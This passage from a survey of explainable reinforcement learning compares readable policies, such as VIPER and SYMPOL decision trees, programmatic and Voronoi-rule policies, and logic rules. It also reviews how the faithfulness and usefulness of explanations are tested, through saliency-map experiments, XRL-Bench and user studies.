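The fourth step is a *straight-through* estimate, which is inexact because it uses the gradient of a smoother function than the one that chooses the actions. Training can also be unstable, since a change to the first test can send many states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues therefore increase the amount of experience they collect between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. The critic, which estimates returns during training, remains a neural network. It doesn't need to be readable because it plays no part in choosing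 actions after training.

The table compares average returns after a million training steps. The distilled trees have up to eight levels.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree | Converted soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −205 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 95 | 94 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,343 |
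| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −221 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, counting tests and leaves, compared with 292 for the distilled trees. The main rule of its mountain-car tree is to push in the direction the car is already moving, the same solution genetic programming found as a one-term formula. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL's trees scored higher than the other trees but fell short of the 200 points that usually count as success.

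Trees did better in grid worlds, where features have distinct values such as "lava" or "wall". In one world with a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL averaged 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which also presents SYMPOL, likewise describes trees as best suited to such tasks. Each test in these trees checks one feature, but landing a spacecraft depends on combinations of speed, angle and height.

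### Copying a network with VIPER

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, distils a network into a decision tree. In their Atari Pong experiment, it repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Play ten games and record the states. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in later rounds.
2. Look up which action the network would take in each recorded state, and add these labelled states to the ones from earlier rounds.
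3. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with a standard algorithm.

VIPER then returns the best tree from all the rounds.

The first two steps come from an older method, DAgger. A tree trained only on the network's own games would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it let a racing car drift towards a wall, for example, it would reach states the network never visits. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with training only on the network's games. They used classic control tasks and simulated robots, and DAgger produced better copies on both.

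The third step is VIPER's own contribution. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network can expect from that state and the minimum is the Q-value of the worst action. Suppose an agent has to balance a pole, with invented numbers. When the pole is upright, the two possible pushes have Q-values of 100 and 99, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall, the values are 90 and 10 and the weight is 80, so VIPER is 80 times as likely to pick this state for the training set. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same formula that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips.

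Bastani and colleagues illustrate the need for weights with a task in which counting disagreements would favour the wrong copy. In a long corridor, the network walks left and turns off just before the end, where it receives a large reward. The right-hand end has a reward almost as large. A copy that always goes left matches the network at every step except one, but it misses the turning and receives nothing, whereas a copy that always goes right differs at almost every step and receives nearly the full reward.

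VIPER's trees performed as well as the networks, or nearly so, but their size varied enormously.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Without the weights, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong. But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of the same size did equally well with and without the weights in the standard version of Pong. They suggest, among other reasons, that the weights help only if the network's Q-values are accurate. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but argues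 that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because they are easier to verify. They measured how far a Pong state could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of five cases, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

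### Policies written as programs

A policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) start from a *sketch*, a set of human-written rules that limit what the program may contain. For the racing game TORCS, the sketch allows "if" statements and PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering tool that keeps a quantity near a target by adding three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change.

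One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it is 0.40. The program then sets the acceleration to

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

where "speed" means engine speed. The car accelerates when the engine is below its target and eases off when the engine speeds up quickly. The program uses 2 of the 29 available sensors.

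Verma and colleagues' search relies on a trained network, much as VIPER does. It lists short programs that the sketch allows and tunes their numbers so that their outputs match the network's on a set of examples. It then uses the best program to drive, adds the situations encountered to the examples, and looks for a better program among similar ones. The search ends when the reward stops improving. The network guides the search, but a program does not have to imitate it perfectly.

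The programs drove more smoothly but more slowly than the network. The table reports smoothness as the standard deviation of the steering actions, so a lower value means smoother driving.

| | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| Lap time, harder track | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Steering variation, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Steering variation, harder track | 0.90 | 0.25 |

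Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap. The same happened when Verma and colleagues left out the situations that the programs themselves had met. Without the network, the search found a program for the easier track that took more than two minutes per lap, and none for the harder one. The "if" statements mattered much less. On the easier track, a program without any was 0.04 seconds slower.

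The programs also completed laps on four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all of them. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the sketch, which rules out many badly behaved policies. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs coped with sharper bends only because they drove more slowly. They halved the part of the reward that favours speed and trained new networks. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the easier track, and 4 of 15 the harder one. But about 70% or more of those 13 also finished each of their two test tracks, and all 4 finished the other two. On the harder training track, these 4 networks averaged 2:24 per lap, faster than the program's 2:38. Much of the programs' apparent advantage therefore came from the reward used to train the original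 networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues think programs have a real advantage in tasks that need a data structure, such as a list of places still to visit. They used a language model to write and improve Python policies for a maze with few walls. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on mazes of any size. A neural network with memory rarely solved even the small training mazes. The comparison rests on a single run and is not quite fair, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

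### One linear rule for each region

A policy may be simple in most situations and complicated in a few. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) therefore divides the state space into regions and gives each region its own linear rule, a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Each state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest, which makes the division a Voronoi diagram.

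The method starts with 100 recorded episodes of a trained network and a single region. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Assign every recorded state to its nearest centre.
2. Fit each region's rule to the network's actions there by gradient descent.
3. In each region, take the states that are more than a set distance from the centre. Use the network's critic to estimate the return if the agent follows the rule's action in each of them.
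4. Select the states with the lowest estimates, sort them into clusters and make the clusters' centres the centres of new regions.

The critic thus directs new rules to states where the current ones seem to do badly. But a low estimate can also mean that the state is bad whatever the agent does. VIPER's weights avoid this problem because they compare the values of different actions in the same state.

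#### A mountain-car policy in three rules

In the continuous version of the mountain car task, the agent chooses a force, negative to the left and positive to the right. With a coarse setting, Deproost and colleagues obtained three regions. The paper gives the position of the last region's centre as −175, evidently a misprint for −0.175.

| Region | Centre (x, v) | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand slope | (−0.880, 0.002) | −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
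| Valley floor | (−0.573, 0.000) | −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| Right-hand slope | (−0.175, 0.044) | 1.000 |

The car starts at rest on the valley floor. At x = −0.5 and v = 0, the second rule gives 0.923 − 1.567 = −0.644, a push to the left. As the car gains speed to the left, v becomes negative and the push gets stronger.

The car enters the left-hand region at about x = −0.73, halfway between the first two centres. If it has stopped at x = −0.8, the first rule gives 7.178 − 6.660 = 0.518, a push to the right.

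If the car is still rolling left at that point, with a velocity of −0.003, the force is a little weaker, at 0.518 − 0.090 = 0.428. Under this rule, the force to the right grows as the car climbs and slows down, so the car turns round.

The second rule applies again when the car returns to the valley floor, but v is now positive. At x = −0.6 and v = 0.03, the force is 1.108 + 1.198 − 1.567 = 0.739, so the rule that first pushed the car left now pushes it right. The third rule then applies full force to the right from about x = −0.37 until the car reaches the top.

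In words, the policy is to push in the direction of travel on the valley floor, or left if there is hardly any movement. High on the left-hand slope, it pushes right. On the right-hand slope, it pushes right as hard as possible.

On the valley floor, the weight of velocity is over 20 times that of position, but velocity never exceeds 0.07 while position varies by tenths, so their effects differ much less than their weights do.

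#### Results on harder tasks

Deproost and colleagues compared their method with a version that places new centres at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Task | Network's return | Critic-guided return | Rules | Random return | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
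| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic's main benefit is fewer rules, almost two thirds fewer on LunarLander. The copy scored almost as well as the network there, but the network fell short of the usual 200-point standard. On BipedalWalker, which simulates a two-legged robot, the copy lost more than a quarter of the network's return. Extra rules didn't help, since the random version had three times as many and did worse.

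### Rules in logic

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. The examples here are an agent's recorded states and actions, and a person supplies the vocabulary, such as "the goal is to the right" or "the next square is free". A rule might be "move right if the goal is to the right and the next square is free". Such rules are easier to read than thresholds on raw numbers, but they can only express what the vocabulary covers.

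Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, use these rules to describe an agent that stays in charge. They propose four measures:

- The *activation rate* measures how well the rules for an action match what the agent really does.
- *Feature coverage* measures how much each feature contributes to the decisions.
- *Syntactic distance* measures how differently two sets of rules are written.
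- *Semantic distance* measures how much they differ in meaning.

The two distances can reveal a change of strategy during training even if the return stays the same. They can also show whether agents that learn together are converging on the same behaviour. All four measures describe the agent only as well as the learned rules do, so the activation rate is the first one to check.

### Must a readable policy perform worse?

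A large enough tree can in principle represent a very complex policy, so using a tree does not by itself reduce performance. The difficulty is finding a good policy that is also small.

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study is the broadest test of this trade-off. They distilled networks into about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. They measured readability without human subjects by rewriting each policy as plain Python that runs one operation at a time, then recording the program's size and its time per decision. On Lunar Lander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. They suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize because a simpler policy copies fewer of the network's quirks.

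No type of policy was best in every environment. A small neural network offered the best balance in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. None of the policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, whose states have 180 features.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, also found both outcomes with trees of up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
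|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On Lunar Lander, the tree beat only a poor network; Marton and colleagues' network scored 241 on the same task. On the two running and walking robots, the trees scored only about half as much as the networks. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. But Kohler and colleagues reported in 2024 that programs with at most 64 nodes matched their network on HalfCheetah, though not on Walker2d. The two papers may have used different networks or different kinds of test, so it remains uncertain how much performance readable policies lose on such robots.

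Return also doesn't measure how smoothly a policy acts. A tree with a fixed action in each leaf can change force abruptly when the state crosses a threshold. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a seven-level tree that balances a pole reliably but with a jittery force that could wear out real hardware, whereas the network's output was smooth. In the racing game, the readable policy steered more smoothly than the network because the output of its formulas changes gradually with the sensor readings.

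### Is a tree with hundreds of nodes readable?

How easy a decision tree is to read depends on what the reader wants to know. VIPER's tree for Pong has 769 nodes, of which 384 are tests and 385 are leaves, but no branch has more than 16 tests. A reader has to check only one branch to learn why the paddle moved up at a certain moment, but may have to read the whole tree to learn whether the policy ever moves away from an approaching ball.

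Kohler and colleagues measure readability by time per decision and by total size. Trees are more readable than neural networks on the first measure, because each decision uses a single branch. On the second, a compact network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. In their 2024 paper, they argue that VIPER's large trees are transparent but not interpretable, because people can't carry out the calculations themselves.

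The number of rules can be misleading too. LunarLander has eight state variables and two continuous actions, so each of the Voronoi method's rules needs 18 numbers, plus 8 for its centre, or about 1,450 numbers for 56 rules. The same calculation for BipedalWalker, with 24 variables and four actions, gives about 14,500. A reader also has to compare the state's distance from every centre to find out which rule applies.

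A distilled tree can be larger than necessary because it also reproduces details of the network's behaviour that the task does not require. Ringer and Tokic's mountain-car trees had up to 340 leaves, although a one-term formula is enough to reach the top. *SPOT* (2025) argues on similar grounds for optimizing trees directly for the return, since a small tree optimized this way can outperform one that imitates a complex policy.

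Developers can also prune a tree after distillation. Ringer and Tokic's most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones and runs the policy again. A rarely visited node may handle an emergency, so if the return drops too far, the method restores the removed nodes and tries smaller groups. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its return fell from 236.5 to 206.4. An intermediate tree with 121 leaves scored only 136.8, so a smaller tree does not always perform worse. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the pruned trees better, and they note that a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

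### When the inputs are pixels

A tree that tests individual pixels would be unreadable at any size, because a test such as "Is the pixel in row 40, column 12 bright?" might detect the ball at one moment and the paddle at the next. The readable game policies in this section therefore use named quantities such as positions and speeds. VIPER's Pong network took images as input, but its tree received the position and speed of the ball and paddle.

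Kohler and colleagues' 2024 programs for Atari games read the coordinates of objects from the game's memory. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the neural networks in six of eight games. They needed tests that compare two coordinates, such as whether the player is to the left of the enemy. Trees that tested one coordinate at a time performed much worse. People can also edit such programs to correct a fault.

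A camera provides no such list of objects. Developers would have to add a detector, usually another neural network, and a reader of the program could not see why the detector mistook one object for another. The list may also leave out information the agent needs. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn when to surface in Seaquest if the list omits the oxygen level, or navigate Ms. Pac-Man's maze if the list treats the walls as background. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* accordingly treats interpretable inputs as a separate goal from interpretable decisions.

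Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to restrict a policy's inputs to named quantities in safety-critical systems, because most proofs about an agent's behaviour require a model of the world in those terms anyway. Many robots also measure their joint angles and speeds directly. When an agent acts on images, a readable policy explains how the agent responds to the objects identified in them, but not how those objects are identified.

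## Testing whether explanations are accurate and understood

An explanation can be accurate or useful to people without being both. *Faithfulness*, which many papers call fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what produces the agent's behaviour. Researchers can test it without human subjects, for example by changing the agent's inputs and checking whether its actions change as the explanation implies. Usefulness depends on the reader, so researchers have to measure it by giving people a task, such as predicting the agent's next action.

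Suppose a mountain-car agent observes the time as well as its position and velocity. Every episode starts from the same spot, and the agent has memorized when to push left and when to push right. Someone who is told that the car "pushes in the direction it is moving" will predict nearly every action correctly, but the explanation is not faithful, because the agent's network ignores velocity. If the car started halfway up the hill, the agent would push at the wrong times and the predictions would fail. A printout of the network's parameters would be faithful, since it describes exactly how the agent chooses, but nobody could use it to predict the agent's actions.

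Many papers leave one or both of these questions open. Of the 238 works Saulières counted, only 55 (23%) compare their explanations with those of other methods, so a developer choosing between two methods will often find that nobody has compared them. The same number include a user study. Milani and colleagues had earlier found user studies in 16 of 74 papers (22%).

### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

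Agents that play Breakout often knock a narrow tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it to the top layers. Saliency maps can highlight the tunnel strongly, which seems to show that the agent has learned to aim at it. If that were so, the tunnel should remain salient when moved to another part of the wall.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this claim and two others. They first examined how researchers used saliency maps, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on them, in 11 of the 90 papers surveyed. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were impossible to test. For example, one paper reported that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver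 as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims based on saliency maps state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned to recognize, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game in a way that should not affect what the agent has learned, and check whether the saliency pattern stays the same.

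Saliency methods that blur part of the screen or cover it with a grey square produce images the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, which has versions of several Atari games where researchers can set each object's position and let the game draw the result. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million steps each. They then made three kinds of saliency map, one based on gradients, one on Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method and one on hiding whole objects.

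In Breakout, the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept it intact. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The strong saliency depended on the tunnel's position, so it was not evidence of a general ability to aim at tunnels.

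**The score in Amidar.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character. One possible reason was that the agent used the score to tell how far it had got along a memorized route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
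- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Each condition covered 50 games of up to 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The saliency map therefore looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

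In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as if the agent were looking out for them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames and concluded that there was no real relationship, although one enemy did become more salient at close range (r = −0.275). When they moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves, the correlations for all five were between −0.07 and 0.04, so even that one pattern was probably not caused by distance.

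#### What defenders of saliency maps can reply

The experiments cover one type of agent and two games. The researchers chose the three hypotheses after watching their own agents, so they did not show that any particular one of the 46 published claims was false, although the tunnel story is well known.

A defender can also argue that the maps were right and only the interpretations were wrong. A saliency map describes how the agent responds to one screen. Perhaps this agent usually made its tunnels in one part of the wall and learned to respond to them only there. The original map would then accurately describe the network's response, and the mistake would be the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels. In Amidar, the map led to the discovery that the agent depended on a number that a human player could ignore. Greydanus and colleagues' maps also exposed agents that relied on artificial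 hint pixels.

Accepting this defence of saliency maps means giving up most of the claims that researchers have based on them. The defence is also consistent with Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use the maps to generate hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by experiment. They note that the experiments do not always require a special simulator. In Breakout, for instance, researchers could make the same changes by editing the image.

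### XRL-Bench: hiding the important features

Testing explanations by changing a game by hand requires a new experiment for every claim. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) automate a narrower test in *XRL-Bench*, which checks whether the features that a method ranks as important affect the agent's output. Their benchmark includes a commercial game from NetEase, the games company where they work.

| Environment | Input | Actions |
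|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty, a basketball game | 520 numbers | 52 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4 |
| Cart Pole | 4 numbers | 2 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 numbers | 2 |
| Breakout | Images | 4 |
| Pong | Images | 6 |

The benchmark compares seven methods that score each feature's importance. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients use the network's gradients. Perturbation saliency is Greydanus and colleagues' method, and SARFA is a variant that focuses on the action being explained. TabularLIME approximates the network around one decision. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed themselves, trains decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees. TabularLIME and TabularSHAP are not available for images.

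Four measures test faithfulness. Two replace features with zero and record how often the agent still chooses the same action. If an explanation is faithful, hiding the features it ranks highest should often change the action, and hiding those it ranks lowest should rarely do so. The other two measures add a little random noise to the features and calculate the average change in the network's output:

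E [ |f(x) − f(x′)| ]

where f is the network, x the original state and x′ the state with noise. This change should be large for important features and small for unimportant ones. Each measure combines the results for different numbers of altered features.

A fifth measure tests *stability*. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input and takes the largest value found among similar states. A high value means that two nearly identical states can receive very different explanations.

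The faithfulness measures can disagree, as these results for Cart Pole show.

| Method | Same action, important features zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant features zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise in important features (higher is better) | Output change, noise in unimportant features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
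| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |

TabularSHAP has the best results in the test that sets features to zero. But in the noise test, the features it rates as unimportant affect the output more than those it rates as important. TabularLIME passes the noise test but fails the zero test. A developer who used only one of these tests could pick a method that fails the other.

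In the four environments with numerical inputs, TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight comparisons that set features to zero. In Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, it was the only method for which the features it rated important mattered more than those it rated unimportant. In the eight comparisons that used noise, TabularLIME came first four times, the gradient methods three times and TabularSHAP once. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results there to the noise measures, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. Another possible reason is that setting a feature to zero changes it much more than noise does, and a feature can matter for one kind of change but not the other.

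Hiding a feature by setting it to zero can also mislead the agent. In Cart Pole, a pole angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so the agent receives the reading for an upright pole instead of no reading. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the features by both raw and absolute importance score and kept the better result. This gave methods that produce negative scores two chances to do well, but SARFA and perturbation saliency had only one because their scores are always positive.

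On images, the gradient methods generally did better than SARFA and perturbation saliency. DeepSHAP was the most stable method in three of the six environments. The methods differed much more in speed. In the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took around 10 seconds.

A good score on this benchmark would not have settled the dispute over Breakout, because a map can correctly rank the pixels around a tunnel as the most important even if the agent has not learned to aim at tunnels. XRL-Bench also covers only methods that score features. Researchers usually test a distilled tree by measuring how often its action matches the agent's, and they can test a counterfactual state by checking whether the agent acts differently there. RACCER's "fidelity" score, despite its name, does not measure faithfulness in this sense.

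### What people learn from two kinds of explanation

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) studied how explanations affect people's *mental models*, meaning their understanding of how an agent works. They built a small strategy game in which a tank must attack one of the objects around it. The tank earns points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. Attacking a large fort may earn more points than attacking a small one, but a large fort also does more damage in return.

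The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None were computer science majors or had taken a course in AI, though 97 had experience with strategy games. They were in four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The reward bars showed the agent's separate Q-values for six types of reward, as in reward decomposition.

After a 20-minute tutorial, participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the tank would attack and gave their reasons before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation. An explanation could therefore help them predict only later decisions. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked.

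The researchers graded these descriptions on four main ideas, each worth 25%: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Two researchers independently graded a fifth of the answers and agreed 90.2% of the time. One of them then graded the rest.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher on general understanding of the agent than the group that saw neither. But participants who saw both also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

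The amount of information may be partly to blame. For every possible action, the system calculated 35 saliency images, five for each of the six reward types and five for the total. The grading could also have penalized participants who correctly noticed the network doing something other than what its designers intended, because the four ideas described what the designers wanted the agent to do.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) also reports an advantage in combining explanations. Its method, COViz, shows what would have happened if the agent had taken another action. Participants were significantly better at working out the agent's preferences when they saw COViz together with reward decomposition.

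The best kind of explanation may also depend on the question. *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024) addresses the choice between kinds of explanation, as does Pierson's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*. In the thesis's user study, alternative explanations built from collected data led to more correct answers about agents and their strategies, but which explanation helped more depended on the context. Participants' reported trust did not directly correlate with their performance. Pierson therefore recommends measuring trust and effectiveness separately.

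### Do counterfactuals help?

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER's counterfactuals on people, using the grid world in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. They recruited 153 participants online, and 121 passed the attention checks. Of these, 63 saw counterfactuals from RACCER and 58 saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL, which generates altered states with neural networks.

Participants studied two agents in turn. For each agent, they saw ten states with the agent's action and two counterfactual states showing when it would have chopped down an obstacle or fired instead. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the other group 70.94% (p = 0.0185).

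One agent preferred cheaper routes, even if they were longer, and the other preferred to finish quickly by chopping through walls. When the researchers asked which agent would be better for saving money and which for saving time, the RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. The difference was not significant, and guessing would have given 50%. People had apparently learned to predict individual actions without noticing each agent's preference.

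The study shows that RACCER's counterfactuals were more helpful for prediction than GANterfactual-RL's. It does not show that they were better than no explanation, because every participant saw counterfactuals. If GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals confused people, participants who saw RACCER's could have predicted better without learning anything from them. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a simulated highway task, along with sequences of actions that would have changed the outcome. The sequences did not help non-experts diagnose and correct the failures.

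#### "Even if" explanations

A *semifactual* explanation describes a change that would have made no difference. For example, a farmer might learn that the yield would have been the same even with less fertilizer. Knowing this can save resources when the outcome was good. In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023), people rated semifactuals as significantly more useful than counterfactuals for explaining why a bank had approved a loan.

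*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) adapts this kind of explanation to agents. Its two methods search for sequences of actions that lead to a noticeably different situation in which the agent would still choose the same action. SGRL-Rewind searches the recent past, and SGRL-Advance looks ahead. In a study with 90 participants, three groups each saw nine examples from either SGRL-Rewind, SGRL-Advance or S-GEN, a method designed for classifiers. The participants then predicted the agent's actions without help.

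| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| SGRL-Advance | 77.58% |
| SGRL-Rewind | 75.00% |
| S-GEN | 68.62% |

None of the differences were statistically significant. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025), which covers both studies, concludes that counterfactuals helped people understand agents better than the baseline did, while semifactuals were well liked but had no significant effect.

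This contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The largest gap between the semifactual methods was 9 percentage points, compared with 5 between the counterfactual methods. But the semifactual study had fewer people in each group, so it was less able to detect a difference. Like the RACCER study, it had no group without explanations. The evidence that people liked semifactuals is also modest. All three methods scored above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the midpoint of that scale is 3.

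### Measuring what people can do

After a user study, researchers often ask people whether an explanation was satisfying, complete or trustworthy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that the answers show people's opinions, not whether the explanation works. The answers may also depend on the participants and the wording of the questions. They want researchers to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do, and propose several measures for debugging and teamwork.

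| What people do | Main drawback as a test |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term aims |
| Choose the agent's goal from a list | Requires a separately trained agent for each goal |
| Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | No agreed way to identify an agent's true sub-goal |
| Find a change that would make the agent act differently | The smallest such change is expensive to calculate |
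| Complete a task together with the agent | The team may succeed without the explanation |
| Avoid getting in the agent's way | Conflicts are hard to measure |

Researchers can also record how long people take, although this is a noisy measure.

The choice of test limits which explanations researchers can compare. If the task is to predict the agent's next action, an explanation that mentions that action gives away the answer. A counterfactual explanation does the same when the task is to find a counterfactual. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanations, as Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft study and Anderson and colleagues' study did. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as the baseline instead.

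#### Can people tell what an agent wants?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) put one of these proposals into practice in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so its goal was to lose a life as soon as possible.

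A hundred people then saw explanations of individual decisions and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal and how well they understood the explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
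|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the video let people identify every goal clearly more often than by guessing. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. With them, people identified that goal 50.5% of the time and did little better than chance on the other three.

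When people used saliency maps to identify an agent's goal, their most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. For example, they most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect an agent to attend to the same things they would if they had its goal. When the network relies on other features, a map can consistently mislead people about the agent's goal.

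The test favours explanations that look ahead. The two that do, the video and the expected rewards, come from Towers's own earlier work. SARFA and the description of the next action address only the immediate decision, so they had less chance of revealing a long-term goal. The video may also have ranked first because watching the agent play is useful even without an explanation. There were no attention checks during the questions, and some participants said the task or the explanations were confusing. These problems make the exact ranking uncertain, but participants' confidence still poorly predicted their accuracy.

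#### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

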